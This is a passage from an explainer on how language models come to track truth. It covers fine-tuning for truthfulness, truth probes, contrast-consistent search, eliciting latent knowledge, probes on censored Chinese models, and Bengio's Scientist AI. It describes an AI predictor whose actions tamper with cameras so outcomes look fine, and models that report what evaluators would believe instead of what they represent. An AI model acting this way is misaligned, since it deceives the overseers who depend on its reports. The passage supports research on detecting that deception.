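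To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, a small chatbot, on truthful answers to 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent, even though the test questions involved unrelated facts. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. Training on two sets of ordinary questions did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. Alpaca seemed instead to have learned which kind of writer to imitate.

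It may also have simply learned to answer "no", which is often right on TruthfulQA because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. The untruthful training lowered it to 31 percent, a much clearer change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can make a model untruthful across subjects than that it can make one truthful.

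Joshi and colleagues also built a small artificial world in which they controlled who told the truth. Invented speakers stated the results of arithmetic operations, each of which had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operation's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful speaker would say that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, while a speaker using the false meaning would say 1.

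In one version, some speakers were mostly right about every operation and others were mostly wrong. A small model trained on their statements learned to expect that a speaker who was right about three operations would also be right about a fourth. In another version, each speaker was right about a different set of operations, so there was no generally truthful group to connect the true answers. The model had still seen true answers for every operation, but it expected the most accurate new speaker to get the fourth one wrong.

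### False statements that cluster

Style is easy to fake, so it matters whether a model can learn about truth without it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler account, the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, which says that true statements tend to appear near true ones, and false statements near false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first statement as false can give "flat" a higher probability after "the Earth is", and so reduce its penalty in training.

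They looked for this clustering in a dataset described in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels whether each event mentioned in an article happened. Among about 71,000 mentions with a definite label, 2.09 percent were false. If false events were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false in 0.044 percent of cases. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high.

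This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the annotators judged each event from the text alone. A "false" event is therefore one that the article presents as not having happened. "The planned attack never took place" would contain a false event even though the sentence may be true. Ravfogel and colleagues call the texts news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled them for *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. The figures show that events that did not happen cluster in encyclopedia articles. False statements plausibly cluster on the web too, but this dataset can't confirm it.

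### A world of four-token sequences

Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy version of clustering to study what it could teach a model. Each training text has only four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. A hidden variable determines whether both attributes are correct or both are random.

| Hidden variable | Subject | Attribute | Subject | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
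| True | Capital of France | Paris | Churchill's nationality | British |
| False | Capital of France | Oslo | Churchill's nationality | Peruvian |

The model isn't given the hidden variable, but it can infer its value from the first attribute. "Oslo" proves the sequence is false. "Paris" is strong evidence the sequence is true, because a random choice among 512 attributes would be right only one time in 512.

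We can calculate exactly how much tracking the hidden variable helps. Suppose a share *ρ* of the sequences is true, there are *N* possible attributes, and the model has memorised every fact and must now predict the last token. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, measured here in bits (−log₂ *p*).

A model that ignores the hidden variable does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about *ρ* and dividing the remaining 1 − *ρ* equally among the *N* attributes. For large *N*, its average penalty is

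−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂((1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

A model that knows the hidden variable pays nothing on true sequences, where it can be certain. On false ones it has to guess among *N* attributes, which costs log₂ *N*. Its average penalty is

(1 − *ρ*) log₂ *N*

When we subtract the second penalty from the first, the terms containing *N* cancel, which leaves

gain = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

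This quantity is the *binary entropy* of *ρ*. It measures how uncertain the hidden variable is before the model has read anything.

| Share of true text | Gain from knowing the hidden variable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

For instance, with 1,000 attributes and 90 percent true text, the average penalty falls from 1.46 to 1.00 bits. The gain is largest when half of the text is false and disappears when all of it is true. Tracking truth therefore helps a model only if its training text contains some falsehoods.

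The formula assumes that the truth of one statement determines the truth of the next, but real text is much less regular. The gain from tracking truth therefore looks much larger in the toy model than in the encyclopedia articles. In those articles, one false event raises the chance that another is false only from 2.1 to 4.3 percent. With clustering that weak, a single earlier statement would provide a gain of about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 bits if the clustering were perfect. A gain this small could still have an effect, because a long document provides evidence from many statements and pretraining covers trillions of words.

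### Facts first, truth later

In the main experiment, 99 percent of the sequences were true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, and at that stage it predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. Its internal activity began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. The change was abrupt, and at about the same time the model became less confident in the memorised attribute whenever the first attribute in the sequence was wrong.

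The order arises because the model detects a falsehood by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues derived this mathematically for a simplified version of the model. When the two attributes match, their contributions to the model's internal activity largely cancel, whereas both remain when they differ. The model then rescales its activity to a standard size, which strengthens its prediction for the second subject after a match and weakens it after a mismatch.

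A model that works this way can detect falsehoods only about things it has memorised. If someone lies about a new event or a company's secret research, the model has nothing to compare the lie with.

The separation took longer to appear when a larger share of the sequences was true, as the entropy calculation suggests. It still appeared when 99.9 percent of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were. The simplified version did learn the separation from true sequences alone, so whether a model needs some false text depends partly on its design.

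Small models trained on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but the model might have learned only that this list matched people with the wrong languages, and nothing wider about truth. The researchers present their mechanism as one possible route and do not claim that large models use it.

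### Truth as the most frequent answer

In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training text. If most sequences gave Lyon as the capital of France, the model would memorise Lyon and treat "Paris" as a sign of an unreliable passage. It follows that a model would accept a lie repeated by most sources and treat the few accurate sources as unreliable, though Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this.

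Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, provides more direct evidence. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. To measure the preference for truth, he added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

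share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent when the errors were random, so it had filtered out some of them. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored about 50 percent or slightly less, so they did not favor the correct solution.

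When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72 percent of pairs when the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent of pairs when the rule supplied 80 percent.

Better measurements did not support Krestnikov's original claim that a model prefers truth because it can store one true rule more compactly than thousands of unrelated errors, and Krestnikov withdrew it. Earlier comparisons had set the correct solution against only one wrong solution. This makes the preference for truth look three or four times as large as it is, because a model spreads its probability for random errors over many wrong solutions.

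In an exception to the main result, models favoured the correct solution, by 56 to 44 percent at 86 million parameters, over one consistent rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem. So a falsehood's consistency alone does not determine whether models favour it over the truth. The largest models had about three billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and mathematical errors may not behave like political lies. In a test on Wikipedia text, however, models also failed to filter out a consistent substitution of "Japan" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Paris".

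If these results carry over to ordinary pretraining, organised lies should be harder to filter out than honest mistakes. Independent mistakes usually differ, like Krestnikov's random errors, but people who lie together have to agree on a story. The seven tobacco executives who testified in 1994 all swore to the same belief about nicotine. An industry that repeats such a claim for decades produces the kind of consistent falsehood that these models failed to reject.

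### Learning which sources to believe

A model could resist a popular lie if it learned during training to give more weight to reliable sources. Two studies from 2023 showed that models can learn this without explicit instruction, at least with artificial data.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, contradicted each other about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no named source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

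| How often the unattributed descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model sided with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned from some chatbots which outlet to follow for other chatbots. Always following the better outlet is the best policy for a model that can give only one answer, but the model then loses whatever the other outlet got right. The model only had to recall the descriptions. Early tests of whether it would also act on the better outlet's description were inconclusive.

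Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) went further in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released in 2023. They gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and put one of two tags in front of each definition. The tags were random strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand. They then trained the model in two stages.

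1. The model saw definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions carrying one tag and always contradicted definitions carrying the other.
2. The model saw only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text. The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

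When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did best on definitions with a third tag it had never seen. This complicates the idea that the model had learned to rely on the reliable tag. The researchers had no explanation for the result, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one.

Real pretraining text rarely has such tags. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models usually get no information about where a document came from, so they have to distinguish sources mainly by style. To measure how much style matters, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people, written in different styles. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version 64 percent of the time, and over the social media version 61 percent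 of the time. It also favoured correct spelling over poor spelling. In a second family of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

To find out why a model prefers some sources over others, researchers attributed some biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. The model came to favour the group that agreed more often with the rest of the training text, even about people described in no other text. The researchers could create or reverse this preference by changing which group agreed with the majority. The preference therefore depended on agreement, so a large enough group of liars who support one another could be favoured in the same way as honest sources.

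### One lie among many truths

Clustering also helps a liar who is usually accurate. Suppose 90 percent of passages are careful, with 99 percent of their statements true, and 10 percent are careless, with half of their statements true. A reader who knows nothing about a passage should put the chance that a statement in it is false at 5.9 percent. After nine true statements, the odds that the passage is careful rise from 9:1 to about 4,200:1, and the chance that the tenth statement is false falls to about 1 percent.

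The co-occurrence hypothesis suggests that a liar who begins with nine true statements makes the lie more believable to the model than it would be alone. This effect should be strongest where the model has no memorised fact to compare with the lie. The hypothesis also makes no distinction between a sincere believer in a false theory and a liar who repeats it, because only the truth of their statements matters.

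An experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made the reliable tag correct for 95 percent of its aliases and the unreliable tag correct for only 5 percent. When they asked the model who the aliases stood for, they found it had absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the true definitions with the unreliable tag. This happened even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones.

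## Can truth be read from a model's internal activity?

As a language model processes a sentence, it computes thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers distinguish many true statements from false ones, perhaps because true statements tend to appear near other true ones in the training text. If researchers could read that distinction directly, they could check a claim without relying on the model's answer, which may repeat a misconception or change under pressure from a persistent user. This check would show only whether the claim is true. The numbers describe the model's processing of the text, so they offer no new evidence about whether the person who made the claim believed it.

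### How a probe works

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from these numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) builds one in four steps.

1. They give the model labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record one layer's numbers at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
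2. They subtract the average over all the training statements, which leaves a list *h* for each statement.
3. They find the list of weights *w* that best separates the true statements from the false ones.
4. They apply the same weights to new statements.

The probability that a statement is true is then

*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h*))

This is logistic regression again, but the inputs are the model's internal numbers instead of word counts, and *w*·*h* is their weighted total. The weights can be pictured as an arrow through the space of possible activity, and researchers call that arrow a *truth direction*.

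The usual score for a probe is the *AUC*, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score near 0 means that the probe almost always rates the false statement higher.

In an early success, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements comparing the size of two numbers, and the probes scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations in two Llama models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that uses only the wording scored 0.49 on the same translations, about the same as guessing. Whatever the probes had learned from numbers also applied to Spanish vocabulary.

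### Finding the direction without labels

A probe's labels come from people, who can be wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activity for both versions. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by reading the last word. Finally it looks for weights that give the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with the smallest average loss:

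loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that assigned 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
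| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss despite giving opposite answers, so the method can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. It also stayed accurate when the prompt began with a series of wrong answers. These had little effect on most of the models, but one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy, while the method applied to its internal activity rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The method therefore seemed able to recover what a model had learned even when its output was false. However, four of the ten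 datasets asked about the sentiment or topic of a text, which is a very different task from judging whether a politician's claim is true.

Many properties besides truth come in consistent opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has an even number of words, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero, even though the probe detects only whether the word count is even.

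Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. To each film review, they added a line giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one in Alice's line. A further test avoids that objection. Alice answered example questions correctly except when they were about companies, and gave no opinion on the final question. When that question was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the labels provided information that logical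 consistency could not.

### Negation, calculation and unfamiliar wording

Labelled probes have their own failures. A probe that has seen only plain statements can get negated ones backwards, rating "Paris is not in France" as true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions in place of one, an account that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes as its starting point. In simplified form,

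activity = average + *t* × *G* + *t* × *s* × *P*

where *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction, and *P* is a direction that reverses with negation.

True and false plain statements differ along *G* + *P*, so a probe trained on them will point roughly that way. Negated statements differ along *G* − *P*. The probe's ability to separate them therefore depends on

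(*G* + *P*)·(*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|²

This is positive if *G* is the longer arrow and negative if *P* is, in which case the probe gets negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the results fit the formula. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and *G* for about 10 percent. Probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, and *G* accounted for more of the variation in the middle layers, where the reversal disappeared. A probe from an early layer can thus look nearly perfect on plain statements while mostly measuring something other than truth. Reversals can also occur without the word "not". In *How High Is 0.6?*, a probe trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than"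 statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Some probes then transferred better. For example, probes trained on single sums scored 1.0 on simple facts, up from 0.96.

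The probes had more trouble with calculation. They worked well on single facts and on two facts joined by "and", but did worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, and even one trained on lists of five scored only 0.82. The model presumably knew where each city was, so the difficulty was in counting. The probes had similar trouble with arithmetic involving two or three operations. Checking the claim that US emissions fell by 12 percent between 2007 and 2017 also requires two figures and a calculation, so a probe might do badly on it even if the model had memorised both figures. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and a larger model, or one that wrote out its working first, might do better.

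Unfamiliar wording weakens the separation as well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements while mostly keeping their meaning, by adding typing errors, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by how low a probability the model assigned to its words. The probes started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but it fell steadily as the wording became less familiar. The same decline occurred in all four model families and on all four datasets, including TruthfulQA.

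Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't be explained by wording the probes hadn't seen. The separation between true and false statements in the model's activity had itself weakened, even for questions the model answered correctly in the standard format. Asking the model whether a statement was true didn't avoid the problem, since that method declined faster than the probes on the simple statements. Liars could exploit this weakness because they choose the wording.

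### Does the activity contain more than the answer?

A probe is useful only if it finds something the model's output doesn't already show. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear probe, trained on a language model's internal activity with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

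Later studies used stronger comparisons and found smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) first predicted a model's errors from information in its output, then added its internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, though the output alone had already scored close to the maximum.

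*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that using a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer was correct added about three percentage points or less over using the question alone, a difference within the noise. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the world, so a model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct, whereas refusing a question is the model's own decision, which its activity must contain somewhere.

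*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's written answer predicted its correctness at least as well as a probe did. But the probe had an advantage on a task that described an ant moving across a grid and asked about a proposed final position. The proposed position alone gave no clue to the answer. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and a measure taken from the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, both scored close to chance.

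If a capable model has no reason to hide its beliefs, asking it may be enough to learn them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses, then tested how much could be learned by asking for a single probability. For the best models, that probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance. Probes are therefore most useful when training has taught a model to say something other than what its internal activity represents. Researchers then need to know which of several things the probe has detected.

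### The truth, or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A second program uses these predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine while something terrible happened. The prediction system may represent the tampering internally, since that helps it predict the picture, but it outputs only the picture. The paper's title names the problem of getting such a system to report the facts it represents internally, including those people cannot check.

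The obvious approach is to train the system on questions that people can answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of system that this could produce: a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to people. Both would pass the training because their answers differ only where people are fooled.

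The same problem affects a probe trained on human labels. Suppose researchers label 1,000 statements, and a successful lie has led them to label 50 wrongly. A direction that perfectly tracks truth matches 950 labels, but one that tracks what the researchers believe matches all 1,000, so training will select the second. If the researchers remove every statement they might be wrong about, both directions match all the remaining labels, and the data give no reason to select the one that tracks truth.

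Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this for AI systems that learn from feedback. They assume that the evaluator rewards whichever answer the evaluator thinks is most probable, and that the system is capable enough to earn the highest possible reward.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every such system will simulate the evaluator.
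- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the method doesn't favour one fully capable system over another.

Under the second result, honesty isn't guaranteed, but it remains possible. The theorem's condition also excludes methods with some basis for favouring direct reporting, perhaps from inspecting the model's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from such inspection as a direction for research but offer no solution.

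How serious the problem is for probes depends on whether models represent human beliefs separately from facts. Farquhar and colleagues think they probably do, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict web text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with probes that generalised reasonably well from limited labels. But good results on questions whose answers the researchers know can't show whether a probe is detecting truth or what people believe.

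### Tests that could tell them apart

The useful cases are those where belief and fact differ.

| Statement | A readout of truth | A readout of what people believe |
|---|---|---|
| True and widely believed | True | True |
| False and widely disbelieved | False | False |
| False but widely believed | False | True |
| True but widely disbelieved | True | False |

A fair test would train the probe on statements from the first two rows and try it on the last two.

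*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) came close to this with beliefs from the past. It compared false claims that people of some earlier period accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that they would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction separating these two groups was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). The probe was therefore not simply measuring what people of the period would have said.

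They also trained the model to play historical characters. It asserted the old beliefs fluently, but training raised the scores of those beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In a model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The test with historical characters only separates truth from what people used to believe. Scientists now agree there is no aether, for example, so a probe that reported the view of an educated person today would also pass.

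Researchers can also create the disagreement themselves. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. But the correct answer was in the models before the researchers taught them the error.

The result is different when the falsehood is part of what the model has learned about the world. *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on texts describing one of four rival versions of the world. A truth direction fitted to the original model still separated ordinary true and false statements in every copy, with an AUC of at least 0.94. But it also gave higher truth scores to the claims of whichever version a copy had learned, and negating the claims reversed the pattern in all 12 cases the researchers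 could test. A probe can therefore work well on ordinary statements and still classify a lie as true if the model has learned it. Conversation may have a similar effect, since *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

### Models trained to repeat censored accounts

Some models give false accounts because their developers trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese models that often refuse to answer or answer falsely when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have learned some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and used an uncensored model, GPT-4.1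 mini, to compile more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers.

The facts about censored subjects were fairly easy to bring out. Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers included 26 percent of them. After the model was trained on examples of honesty unrelated to those subjects, its answers included 73 percent.

Casademunt and colleagues then tried to detect which of the models' original answers were false. They trained probes on pairs in which the same sentence, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, followed an instruction to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. The probes could classify the censored answers even though the pairs had no connection with Chinese politics. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate.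 This came close to the performance of the uncensored model. The probes did worse than this method on Qwen3-32B and about equally well on the smaller model, and their main advantage was that they needed less compute to run.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer contained errors, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also reports that methods that rely on a model to report its own deception transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another. The success with censored answers may therefore be partly due to censorship training that changed what the models write about a subject without changing how they assess someone else's text.

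This test is more natural than one using a model trained to respond to the name "Bob", but it doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or what people believe. The facts that the models suppress are widely published and believed outside China, and the answer key came from a model trained on such material. A probe that detected what most writers outside China believe would therefore score as well as one that detected the truth.

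A stricter test would use a falsehood that fooled nearly everyone, including the people who labelled the probe's training data, but that some of the model's training text contradicted. The tobacco industry's files could have provided such a case before 1994, if a model's training text had included both the public denials and the internal memos. To pass, a probe trained on uncontroversial statements would have had to classify the denials as false, even though there were thousands of them and only a few memos.

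## Could a model be trained to separate "someone said it" from "it is true"?

Researchers use a probe to search a trained model for a distinction that nobody marked in its training text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to mark the distinction in the text before training begins. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the planned system, which he calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory.

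They mainly worry that an AI system might acquire its own goals, partly by imitating people. But their remedy also applies to human lies, because it stores ordinary text as a record of what people said and leaves the model to estimate how much of it is true.

### Two kinds of record

The first step is *contextualisation*, which Bengio used to call "truthification". It turns raw text into two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that someone asserted something, along with the source, venue and date. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement.

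Under this scheme, William Campbell's testimony becomes "William Campbell of Philip Morris USA told a congressional subcommittee in April 1994: 'cigarette smoking is not addictive'". The record is true even though the claim is false, so a model can learn from it without learning the claim as fact.

The factual form can also express a hypothesis, such as "cigarette smoking is addictive", that has no label in the data marking it true or false. The hypothesis is then a latent variable, and the model has to estimate the probability that it is true.

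An invented magazine passage shows the conversion: "Advertisements for the Veltra phone say it runs for 20 hours on one charge. Reviewer Ana Moss says it won't last a working day. Our test phone ran for 12 hours."

| Record after contextualisation | Kind |
|---|---|
| Veltra's advertisement of 3 March 2026 stated: "The Veltra phone runs for 20 hours on one charge" | Communication act |
| Ana Moss wrote in a review of 9 March 2026: "It won't last a working day" | Communication act |
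| A Veltra phone ran for 12 hours in a test on 10 March 2026 | Factual observation |
| The Veltra phone runs for 20 hours on one charge | Hypothesis, with a probability to estimate |

The third row assumes that the figure comes straight from the test equipment. If it came only from the article, it would be a communication act by the magazine. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

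### Explaining a claim without accepting it

Scientist AI would have two main parts. The *Predictor* gives the probability that a statement is true, and the *Explainer* generates statements that might explain a record. For the advertisement, these might be that the maker wants to sell phones or that its engineers made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to always include the claim itself, here that the phone runs for 20 hours. The Predictor therefore has to give the probability that a claim is true whenever it has to explain why someone made that claim.

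The testimony calculation assumed that the listener knew how likely the source was to make the claim if it was true and if it was false. Here the model must estimate both how careful the maker is about the truth and whether the battery claim is true. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the maker is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careless maker advertises 20 hours with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. A careful maker does so with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1, through honest error, if it is false. A 12-hour test result is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. It is possible even if the claim is true, because a good phone line can include a faulty phone.

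| Possible explanation | At first | After the advertisement | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, careful maker | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| Claim true, careless maker | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| Claim false, careful maker who made an error | 25% | 4% | 8% |
| Claim false, careless maker | 25% | 32% | 76% |

The advertisement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 64 percent, and the test lowers it to 15 percent. The test also raises the probability that the maker is careless from 64 to 84 percent, because the wish to sell phones now explains the advertisement better than the truth of the claim does. If the model had known from the start that the maker was careless, the advertisement would have left the claim at 50 percent. Likewise, if the reviewer works for a rival and would have complained about any Veltra phone, her review is no evidence.

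The last row includes both a maker who knows the claim is false and one who never checked. To separate the liar from the bullshitter, the Explainer would have to generate another statement about what the maker believed. The framework allows this, so it could in principle represent whether a claim is true separately from whether its maker was sincere. But Bengio and colleagues class beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so the system could only give a probability that someone lied.

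### What the training aims at

The Predictor would assign a probability to a whole statement instead of to the next word. In the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

The target for that output is the posterior probability of the statement given all the training records:

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*)

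Here *y* is the statement, *x* is any context the user supplies and *Dₙ* is the set of *n* records. The prior, *P*₀, covers possible causal accounts of the world and favours those with shorter descriptions. Nobody could calculate the posterior *Pₙ* exactly, because that would mean weighing every such account against every record, so a neural network, *Q*, approximates it. Training minimises a penalty that is zero only when *Q* matches *Pₙ* on every question. Bengio and colleagues specify what the penalty must achieve but do not commit to one formula.

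Nobody can check most hypotheses directly, so the training has to work through the records that they help to explain. If *X* is a claim and someone has asserted it, then

*P*(assertion) = *P*(assertion | *X*) × *P*(*X*) + *P*(assertion | not *X*) × *P*(not *X*)

The assertion is on record, so training can penalise a low value on the left. Training raises that value by adjusting the numbers on the right, including the probability of *X*.

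A single assertion leaves those numbers undetermined, however. In this made-up example, two opposite opinions of the claim explain the record equally well.

| | *P*(*X*) | *P*(assertion \| *X*) | *P*(assertion \| not *X*) | *P*(assertion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probably true, source usually honest | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Claim probably false, source usually wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |

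Contrast-consistent search had a similar difficulty because it could sort statements into two groups but couldn't identify which group was true. To resolve this ambiguity, Scientist AI needs other records, such as measurements or claims by the same source that the model can judge independently.

### Why facts might explain text better than imitation

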